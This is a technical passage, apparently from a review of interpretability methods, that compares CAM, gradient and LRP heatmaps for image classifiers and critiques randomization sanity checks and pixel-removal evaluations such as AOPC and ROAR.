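Rao and colleagues suggest an explanation. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input values across all pixels add up to the class score. If each part of the score depends mostly on a small region, the values in that region add up to roughly the region's contribution to the score, even when individual pixels have large values of opposite sign. Blurring approximates these local sums.

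Smoothing lowers the map's resolution. A window of 129 pixels has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, the width of one Grad-CAM cell on ResNet50. Pixel-level maps do contain reliable information about regions, but they have to lose most of their fine detail before they localize as well as Grad-CAM. This result is therefore not evidence that the fine detail is reliable.

Blurring did little to bring gradient × input heatmaps closer to Grad-CAM in networks with batch normalization. On ResNet152, the rank correlation between the two methods rose only from 0.10 to a maximum of 0.18. VGG19 normally has no batch normalization, but a version with it also showed no systematic improvement, which suggests that batch normalization is the cause.

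Rao and colleagues think that batch normalization scrambles the signs of contributions because it centres each feature map around zero. Suppose a feature map has an average activation of 4 and feeds a neuron with a weight of 1. Centring changes the contribution of an activation of 3 from 3 to −1. The bias makes up the difference of 4, but it has no location in the photograph, so blurring the heatmap cannot restore it. Blurring still improved integrated gradients on these networks.

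### Attempts at finer CAM maps

Others have instead tried to give Grad-CAM a finer grid. Simply applying it to an earlier layer fails because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which gives every cell in the map the same weight. Early feature maps respond to edges, and the same edge detector can respond to the object in one place and the background in another.

LayerCAM, a method from 2021, gives each cell its own weight, which is the gradient at that cell if positive and zero otherwise:

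$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big)A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in discarding negative gradients. If one feature map contributes 3 at a cell and another contributes −2, HiResCAM gives the cell 1 and LayerCAM gives it 3. LayerCAM avoids the error that Grad-CAM introduces by averaging gradients, and its maps are empty over disconnected photographs, but they become noisy at early layers, as gradient maps do.

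Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) propose another method, FG-CAM, in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. They multiply each of the last feature maps by its Grad-CAM weight, pass the results down through the network one layer at a time using LRP's z+ rule, and add them up only at the layer with the desired resolution. If they continue to the pixels, they use the bounded rule for the last step.

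They compared the methods at the same layers of VGG16 with batch normalization. On 500 photographs with a single object in a box, they measured the share of each heatmap that fell inside the box:

| Method | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.4% | 31.6% | 30.8% |
| LayerCAM | 49.3% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 51.5% | 51.0% | 50.9% |

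FG-CAM's results in pixel-removal tests also worsened very little as the grid became finer, while Grad-CAM's worsened sharply. A variant that removes noise from the last feature maps before the downward pass placed about 65% of the heatmap inside the box at all three resolutions. The z+ rule helps explain this stability because it divides each cell's value among nearby locations without changing its sign, so a map that starts on the object mostly stays there.

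Qiu and colleagues describe the faithfulness of LRP as "too low", and FG-CAM did beat it in their tests. At the pixel level, the combined score for removing and restoring pixels was 0.52 for FG-CAM and 0.45 for LRP. But their version of LRP used the z+ rule in every layer above the pixels, including the fully connected layers. As the previous section showed, the z+ rule loses the evidence that separates one class from another when applied near the output. FG-CAM and this version of LRP use the same rules below the last spatial layer, so the comparison tests only how they handle the top of the network. The result supports starting with Grad-CAM's weights instead of the z+ rule, but it doesn't show that LRP in general is unfaithful. Qiu and colleagues also didn't compare FG-CAM with the combination that Rao and colleagues used, which has the ε rule at the top.

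*Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) combines many maps, one for each cell of the grid, to locate objects from earlier layers of a ResNet. It reports that even a competing method designed for intermediate layers had 30.97% lower accuracy in outlining objects at the first group of layers than at the last. Its goal is to find the whole object, and HiResCAM's results show that this goal can favour a less faithful map.

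### Splitting a network into two parts

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, change the network before they explain it. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks, $f = g - h$, each with only non-negative weights. Both parts are monotone, which means that their output never falls when an input rises. The rewriting needs no retraining, because any ReLU can take the form

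$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q) = \max(p, q) - q.$$

Here $p$ collects the positive contributions to a neuron and $q$ the negative ones. For the small network from the earlier sections, with $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2)$, this gives

$$g = \max(2x_1, x_2) + x_1, \qquad h = \max(3x_2, x_1) + x_2.$$

At (2, 1), $g$ is 6 and $h$ is 4, so the score is still 2. The gradient of $g$ is (3, 0) and that of $h$ is (0, 4), and their difference is the original gradient, (3, −4). The split therefore separates the evidence for the class from the evidence against it, and terms cannot cancel within either part.

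Three heatmap methods use this split. SplitGrad takes the gradient of one or both parts, SplitCAM applies LayerCAM's formula to them, and SplitLRP applies LRP. In a deep network, the values in both parts grow very large because nothing is subtracted, so the methods need a correction at each layer to keep the values manageable.

*Hidden Monotonicity* reports improvements over the best existing results on VGG16 and ResNet18 in every category of test it used, but the differences are less marked when methods are compared at the same layer. At layer 14 of VGG16, SplitCAM placed 56.3% of its heatmap on the object and LayerCAM placed 57.6%. Their scores in a pixel-removal test, where lower is better, were also close, at 2.73 for SplitCAM and 2.79 for LayerCAM. SplitCAM was clearly more stable, as small changes to the photograph altered LayerCAM's map about two and a half times as much as SplitCAM's.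 At layer 12, SplitCAM placed more of its heatmap on the object (65.1%), but its pixel-removal score was worse (4.72). The choice of layer thus affected these two measures more than the choice between SplitCAM and LayerCAM did.

Without the numerical correction, subtracting the split's two gradient maps gives back the ordinary gradient and its noise, so the picture is cleaner only if the two maps are shown separately. But a map of $g$ alone explains $g$, not the class score. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with non-negative inputs, $g$ is $x_1 + x_2$ and $h$ is $x_2$. The map of $g$ attributes part of $g$ to $x_2$, although $x_2$ has no effect on the score. A reader would need the map of $h$ beside it to see that this contribution cancels.

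## Whether the heatmaps depend on the model's weights and on the class

A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. The weights near the top determine how much each feature counts for each class. If a heatmap explains a prediction, it should change when someone replaces these weights or asks about a different class. Researchers can test for both changes without knowing what the correct heatmap looks like.

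### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two randomization tests. For the first, they computed a heatmap from a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer from the top down, recomputing the heatmap after each layer, until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomized only one layer at a time and left the others intact. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

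They compared the maps before and after with four measures:

- the Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order
- the same correlation for absolute values, which disregards whether a pixel counted for or against the class
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches by their average, contrast and pattern
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges

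The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps reportedly did not change, even with every layer randomized. The paper also shows virtually indistinguishable guided maps of a hand X-ray from a network trained to estimate a child's bone age and from a copy of it with random weights.

With gradient × input, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because randomization changes the gradient but not the photograph it multiplies. The correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same applies to LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases.

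For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8. They trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. Plain gradient maps changed substantially compared with those from a network trained on the correct labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so someone who saw only such a map could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

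*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The claim that guided maps never change is therefore too strong, and the X-ray comparison may have the same problem. But experiments in *When Explanations Lie* also confirmed that guided maps stay the same when only the last layer is randomized.

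Grad-CAM's success also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is probably because enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so even different maps can look alike within a small patch.

Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP on MNIST using only the ε rule, not the z+, αβ or γ rules or any combination of rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists deconvolution among the methods that failed their test, but they did not test it. Sixt and colleagues later tested deconvolution and several LRP rules.

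### How the z+ rule loses the class

Sixt and colleagues found that most LRP maps also barely changed when the top layers were random, and they gave a mathematical reason. At each layer, the z+ rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix of fractions, none of which is negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column means that the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes 40% and 60% to the same two neurons. The backward pass starts with (1, 0) to explain one class and with (0, 1) to explain the other.

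| Layers passed | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two maps to 30% of its previous size. After four layers, the difference is less than 1% of its original size and both maps are close to (4/7, 3/7), so the starting class has almost no effect on the result.

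The columns of the matrix product $Z^4$ are the two maps in the last row. When all the columns of a matrix are multiples of a single column, the matrix has rank one, and multiplying it by any vector gives that column up to a scale factor. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as more matrices are multiplied, under the fairly mild condition that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Each new column is a mixture of the earlier ones, so the columns can only move closer together.

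Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices and layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after about seven multiplications. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where a neuron can pass relevance only to nearby locations. With 1 × 1 filters, convergence happens separately at each location.

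Negative entries do not always prevent the convergence. Suppose each neuron has one positive and one negative contribution, and the αβ rule uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The columns of the matrix could then be (2, −1) and (−1, 2). After four layers, the two starting classes give (41, −40) and (−40, 41). The matrix product is again close to rank one, so changing the starting class does little more than reverse the signs of the map.

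### Which rules failed

Sixt and colleagues measured what they call cosine similarity convergence by starting the backward pass from two random vectors instead of two classes. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two resulting relevance vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images, with five random vectors per image.

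Deep Taylor decomposition, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and most LRP variants reached a similarity of at least 0.99. With the z+ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the signal, so it isn't a chain of fixed matrices and fails for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery theory for this failure.

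| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 throughout | No convergence, since it behaves like gradient × input |
| z+ rule throughout | Very fast convergence |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | Convergence despite the negative entries |
| α = 5, β = 4 throughout | Weaker on VGG-16 but considerable on ResNet-50, with noisy maps |
| LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, αβ rule in the convolutional layers | Convergence begins at the convolutional layers |

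Sixt and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler test on the trained networks, which compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z+ maps for the two animals looked the same.

Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It compares each activation with the activation for a reference image, such as a black or blurred one, and tracks positive and negative contributions separately. At each weighted sum, a negative weight can turn negative relevance positive and positive relevance negative. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, each of the two streams became a non-negative chain and DeepLIFT converged too.

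The last row of the table is close to the way many people now use LRP. On VGG-16, these maps change when the top layers are random, because the fully connected layers still pass class information to the last spatial layer, which can make each region brighter or darker. But Sixt and colleagues found that the pattern the backward pass then produces within each region hardly changes. If a region has a relevance of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the backward pass always divides it 57% to 43% between two pixels, the pixels get 3.42 and 2.58 for "cat" and 1.14 and 0.86 for "dog". The region is three times as bright for "cat", but the pattern within it is the same. Guided Grad-CAM has a similar limitation.

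Sixt and colleagues expected the combination to do worse on ResNet-50, because the network's average pooling gives every location in the last spatial layer the same gradient and its 3 × 3 filters mix relevance quickly across a 7 × 7 grid. They report that convergence spreads over the whole map. Rao and colleagues later found, however, that a similar combination picked out the right photograph in a grid on ResNet152, where the z+ rule preserves the sign of the relevance in each quarter. Class information about large regions can evidently survive, whether or not the fine detail does.

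### How much a faithful map should change

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, argue that the randomization tests set the wrong standard. They point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods under randomization but better in a test that blurred the most relevant patches. They attribute this difference partly to the similarity measures and partly to the networks.

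SSIM multiplies one term for how close the averages of two patches $A$ and $B$ are by another for how well their patterns match. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the pattern term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}.$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the two patches vary together, and the variances in the denominator measure how much each patch varies by itself. If the patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is the SSIM. In the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, two maps of random noise had an average SSIM of 0.0008. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The plain gradient's good score may partly reflect how noisy it is.

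The other part of the argument is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its computation intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake in an image, no weights above them can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth five times and computed LRP maps with the γ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. Outlines of a fish and a flagstick remained visible, and the lake and grass were still largely blank.

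Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose activations of 10 and 1 feed the same neuron through random weights drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the larger activation contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time. The regions that strongly activated the lower layers will therefore probably dominate the partly random network's score too.

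Skip connections preserve even more of the original activations. When Binder and colleagues randomized a convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores, because the skip connection carried the old activations around the randomized layer. The part of the LRP maps that came through the skip connection barely changed, while the part that came through the randomized convolution changed a great deal. Because the network had changed only partly, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

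These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues still accept that randomizing the weights should affect the explanation, but they would use the test only to check whether it does. They also recommend keeping the signs of the map values, because taking absolute values makes maps look more alike.

Their argument works less well as a defence of using the z+ rule in every layer. It explains why two maps share some structure, but not why the maps for a cat and a spaniel are almost identical in an intact network that gives them different scores. The problem with SSIM also doesn't affect the convergence measure, which doesn't use SSIM.

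### Tasks that make different maps look alike

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a different objection, that the task itself could make correct maps of a trained network and a random one look alike. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background, so the trained network uses the digit and the random network also responds to it. Many ImageNet photographs are similar in that they show one centred object. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison between networks because it affects both the trained network and the images used to test it.

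They therefore designed tasks for which the trained and random networks should have different maps, and tried the plain gradient and guided backpropagation on them:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Its guided maps for intact digits differed clearly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and their guided maps highlighted the shape and the digit respectively.
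- They placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet18 to name the one from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. Guided maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from one trained on ordinary ImageNet, highlighted both pictures.

Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what a network has learned, at least on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

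Yona and Greenfeld's conclusion goes too far, because each of their experiments compared whole networks whose convolutional filters had also learned different things. A network that is not trained to recognize baboons can learn filters that respond weakly to them, and the guided map will show this. Nie and colleagues found the same dependence on trained filters, but very little on the fully connected layers that combine the filters' responses into class scores. To test for dependence on those layers, Yona and Greenfeld would have had to compare one network's maps for two objects that it could classify. They also judged example maps by eye and did not measure how similar they were.

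### Revised tests and other measures

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the randomization test. The Smooth version averages over many noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The Efficient version randomizes all the weights at once and, instead of using similarity measures, checks how much the map's complexity, roughly how disordered it is, rises afterward. A map of random dots would show no rise because it is already disordered. An earlier workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, reports that the changes made the test more reliable. The revised test still doesn't check whether a map marks the right pixels, only whether it depends on the weights.

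Recent papers still use different measures. In January 2026, *Hidden Monotonicity* randomized the last three layers of VGG16 and measured the change with SSIM, but it acknowledged the criticism and treated the test as only a complementary check. In May 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* left out SSIM because of that criticism and used HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. These measures don't remove the problem with noise, because the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues shows that random maps score close to zero on both too. The rank correlation of absolute values also discards the signs, which Binder and colleagues recommend keeping.

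*qZACH-ViT* (July 2026) showed that the choice of similarity measure can change the result of a randomization test. It tested a transformer for medical images that produces its own heatmap. After randomization, the rank correlation between the patches in the old and new maps was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity between the two maps was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the heatmap had clearly failed the test.

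Smooth maps without negative values can easily produce this contradiction. The maps (5, 4, 5, 6) and (5, 6, 5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although the most important location in one is the least important in the other. The cosine is high because both maps average 5 and vary little between locations. Grad-CAM maps are also non-negative and smooth, so a high similarity score after randomization wouldn't prove that they ignore the weights.

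### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a heatmap stays almost the same when the network's scores change, it cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another. This happens with guided backpropagation when the last layer is randomized, and with the z+ rule applied in every layer when the heatmap is computed for a different class. Such a heatmap can still show which parts of the image passed through the learned filters.

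Passing the test shows much less. Random dots pass, and so does a noisy gradient. A high-resolution map can also pass because its large regions become brighter or darker, even if the fine detail within them stays the same. Sixt and colleagues' cosine measure comes closer to testing the detail because they computed it separately at each location, so an overall change in brightness there does not affect it. By that measure, combining LRP-0 at the top of the network with the αβ rule below makes the large regions depend on the class, but the fine detail still does not.

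### Subtracting the other classes

Contrastive LRP tries to make LRP class-discriminative by subtracting the relevance of the other classes. Gu and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a version that starts with the target's class score $S_t$ and gives each of the other $N-1$ classes an equal penalty:

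$$R_t = S_t, \qquad R_n = -\frac{S_t}{N-1} \quad (n \neq t)$$

The backward pass then continues as before, and the method sets negative pixel values to zero. Features that support every class equally should largely cancel, leaving those that distinguish the target class.

Iwana and colleagues object to the equal penalties. An ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, and most of them have nothing to do with a given photograph. If a zebra stands next to an elephant, the elephant class gets the same small penalty as "banjo". They propose softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), which sets the penalties according to the network's probabilities $p$:

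$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\,p_n \quad (n \neq t)$$

SGLRP starts with the gradients of the target's probability with respect to each class score. Suppose the target is "zebra", with a score of 10, and the network gives probabilities of 0.6 to "zebra", 0.3 to "elephant" and 0.1 to "banjo". The contrastive method starts with 10 for "zebra" and −5 for each of the other two classes. SGLRP starts with 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so it penalizes "elephant" three times as much as "banjo".

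In both methods the starting values add up to zero, so the heatmap shows which pixels favour the target class over its competitors, rather than dividing the class score among the pixels as ordinary LRP does. This comparison is often what people want to know.

Iwana and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. They masked a patch of up to 9 × 9 pixels around the highest value in each map and recorded the change in the target class's probability. For the correct class, SGLRP did better than ordinary and contrastive LRP at every patch size, while Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP for patches of 5 × 5 pixels or more. For the second most probable class, SGLRP did best at every size and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than contrastive LRP. Masking the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised the probability of the second class, which suggests that LRP had marked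 the main object instead.

The comparison favours SGLRP somewhat, because SGLRP explains the target's probability, which is also what the test measures. Masking a competitor can raise that probability without changing the target's class score. The ordinary LRP in the comparison also used the z+ rule at the top of the network, where the rule does most harm. Iwana and colleagues found that SGLRP did badly when the target filled the whole photograph or was only a minor part of it, as in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce".

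Sixt and colleagues argue that subtraction doesn't solve the convergence problem. In the two-neuron example, a contrast between the classes starts at (1, −1). After four layers of the z+ rule it shrinks to about (0.008, −0.008), which is the difference between the two nearly identical maps. Rescaling makes this difference visible, but it can't restore class information that the backward pass has lost. The subtraction should therefore work best where some of that information survives, as it does between separate regions. The masking results suggest that enough survives on VGG16 to find the right object, but they don't test the details within it.

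### Class information in guided backpropagation maps

Subtraction can also reveal class information in guided backpropagation maps. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, retrained VGG16 on photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They compared the guided maps for each pair of classes in a photograph. Nearly the same pixels were non-zero in both maps, but their values differed. The relative difference between the averages of the two maps ranged from 0 to 0.8. Software usually hides this difference by rescaling each map before displaying it.

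A difference in averages is weak evidence, however. If one map is simply twice as bright as the other, the relative difference is 0.5, but the maps give the same account of where the evidence lies. A more useful question is whether the maps still differ after rescaling. Gu and Tresp divided each colour channel of a guided map $g$ by the sum of its values, subtracted the map for another class and kept the positive part:

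$$D^{k} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g^{k}}{\sum g^{k}} - \frac{g^{m}}{\sum g^{m}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the class to explain and $m$ is the class to compare it with. If the two maps differ only in brightness, the result is zero everywhere.

They tested the result on photographs altered slightly so that VGG16 misclassified them. The subtracted maps changed after the alteration, while ordinary guided maps looked the same. In a photograph of a vulture, the subtracted map highlighted the head when the network answered correctly and the wings when it answered "kite". Disturbing the pixels that the subtracted maps ranked highest also restored more of the network's accuracy than disturbing those that the other heatmaps ranked highest.

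This is better evidence that guided maps contain some information about the class, contrary to the strongest claims. But subtraction can recover only the information that the backward pass has kept. In the earlier two-input example, guided backpropagation gave the same map, (2, −1), for $h_1$, $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_1 - 5h_2$. Subtracting any of these maps from another gives zero, although the classes respond very differently to $h_2$.

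## Tests that remove pixels or use images with known answers

To check whether a heatmap marks the right pixels, which randomization tests do not do, researchers either remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how the network's output changes, or build images in which they know in advance what matters. The two approaches have produced contradictory rankings. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in one test and the worst in another, and guided backpropagation has sometimes done worse than a random guess and sometimes several times better than Grad-CAM.

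### Deleting pixels and tracking the score

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a general deletion test for heatmaps of photographs:

1. Divide the photograph into small regions and rank them by the heatmap, most relevant first.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random pixel values and record the class score.
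3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier regions replaced, until $L$ regions are gone.
4. Average the drop in the score over all the steps and all the photographs.

They call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( S(x^{(0)}) - S(x^{(k)}) \Big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over photographs. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 6, 5 and 5 as the first three regions are replaced. The drops are 0, 4, 5 and 5, so the area is 3.5. If another heatmap's ranking gives scores of 9, 8 and 5, the area is 2. Both scores end at 5, but the first area is larger because the first heatmap ranks the important region higher.

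An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly if the heatmap is good. Deleting the least relevant pixels first produces the same images in reverse order if both tests use the same fill.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, deconvolution and the plain gradient on 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. They replaced 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, which together cover 15.7% of a photograph, and repeated the process ten times to average out the random fill. LRP had the largest area on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The plain gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than a random ranking. They note that the network used for SUN397 was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 photographs were less like its training data and its gradients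 may have been less meaningful.

The test did not include Grad-CAM, which came later, or guided backpropagation. It also suits LRP better than it suits the gradient, because a gradient describes small changes in a particular direction, while the test replaces whole regions with arbitrary values.

Samek and colleagues also argue that a good heatmap should be simple, and they measured simplicity by image file size. LRP maps averaged 154 to 155 KB as PNG files, and gradient maps averaged 177 to 183 KB. This measure favours low-resolution maps. A Grad-CAM map enlarged from 49 values is very smooth, so it should compress well even if it highlights the wrong object.

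### How the settings favour coarse or fine maps

Which heatmap scores best can depend on the size of the regions replaced. Suppose a class score is the sum of contributions from eight pixels in a row, and replacing a pixel removes its contribution. The four pixels in the left block contribute 6, −3, 0 and 0, and the four in the right block contribute 2 each, so the score is 11.

A perfect fine map lists the eight contributions. A perfect coarse map has only two values, 3 for the left block and 8 for the right, and spreads each evenly over its four pixels. The table shows the score after removing either the two highest-ranked pixels or the highest-ranked block, and a lower score is better.

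| What the test removes | Heatmap and ranking | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two single pixels | Fine map, signed values | 3 |
| Two single pixels | Fine map, absolute values | 8 |
| Two single pixels | Coarse map | 7 |
| One block | Fine map, block ranked by its highest pixel | 8 |
| One block | Fine map, block ranked by the sum of its values | 3 |
| One block | Fine map, block ranked by the sum of absolute values | 8 |
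| One block | Coarse map | 3 |

The fine map scores better when single pixels are removed because it shows which pixel contributes 6. It can score worse when whole blocks are removed, even though its values are all exact. Ranking the blocks by their highest pixel selects the left block, which contributes less in total.

Taking absolute values hurts the fine map in both versions of the test because it turns the −3 into apparent support for the class. It doesn't change the coarse map, where the 3 is already subtracted from the 6, or Grad-CAM maps, which have no negative values.

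The replacement value matters too. Suppose the score is the total brightness of a white stripe, five pixels wide, on a black background, with white counting as 1, so that the score is 5. If we paint any two pixels of the stripe black, the score falls to 3. If we instead replace them by interpolating between the nearest remaining pixels, the score depends on which two we remove. Removing the second and fourth leaves the score at 5, because both have white neighbours and become white again. Removing the first two lowers it to 4, because they lie between a black pixel and a white one and become 1/3 and 2/3.

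Filling removed pixels from their neighbours favours heatmaps whose highest values form a solid patch, as they usually do in Grad-CAM maps. A scattered map may score worse even if it marks equally important pixels. Testing with several region sizes and fills would at least show whether a ranking depends on these choices.

### Images the network has never seen

Ordinary photographs don't contain squares of random colours, so a score may fall because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on, whether or not the missing pixels were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered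 in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

Comparing each heatmap with a random ranking, as Samek and colleagues did, corrects for part of this, but not for damage that depends on the shape of the replaced area. A heatmap that scatters the replacements can create misleading textures, while one that concentrates them may leave most of the photograph looking normal.

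Hooker and colleagues also tried artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until the useless features were gone.

### Removing pixels and retraining

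This led Hooker and colleagues to develop a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They computed a heatmap for every training and test photograph, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch. If the heatmaps had ranked the informative pixels highest, the new network should do badly. They used ResNet50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five networks for each setting.

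Guided backpropagation did surprisingly poorly. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, where lower is better for the heatmap:

| Pixels replaced | Random ranking | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65% | 72.29% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 71.91% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 71.18% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 71.48% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 70.38% |

The paper's text describes guided backpropagation as worse than random at every level, but its figures show a small advantage at 10% on all three collections. That level matters because people mostly look at the brightest parts of a heatmap. Still, the lead on ImageNet is only about a third of a percentage point, which is little reason to recommend the method.

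The result also depends on the signs of the map's values. When ROAR removes the top 90% of a signed map, the most negative pixels remain, and in a guided map these can also lie on the object. Squaring the values before ranking improved the guided maps' result by 8.43 percentage points at the 90% level, and squared maps did slightly better than random. Absolute values had the opposite effect in the eight-pixel example because that test tracked a class score. In ROAR, the retrained network can use any informative pixel, including one that counted against the class in the original network.

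Combining squaring with averaging made a much bigger difference. On Birdsnap, Hooker and colleagues squared the guided backpropagation maps of 15 noisy copies of each photograph and averaged them. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy fell to 5.21%, compared with 38.12% for a random ranking and 59.76% for ordinary guided backpropagation. They noticed that the pixels removed using these averages tend to cover whole objects, while those removed using the other heatmaps are more scattered, but they did not establish why the averages did better.

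### What retraining measures

ROAR avoids the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on the altered images and testing that network instead of the one that produced the heatmap. For the horse classifier that relies on a watermark, a faithful heatmap marks the watermark, and ROAR deletes it from every photograph. The new network can learn to recognize the horses instead and may be just as accurate, in which case the faithful heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is gone.

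*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) gives a proof using an image of two pixels. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is random. One network relies on the first pixel and another, wrongly, on the second, so an accurate heatmap marks a different pixel for each network. Deleting the marked pixel destroys the information about the label only for the first network. If the heatmap always marks the first pixel, deletion destroys the information in both cases, and the ROAR result improves even though the heatmap no longer depends on the network.

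The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) was early to raise this objection. If the heatmaps for bicycles always mark two circles, the retrained network can recognize a bicycle by the two circular holes, and the heatmap scores poorly because its shape is so distinctive.

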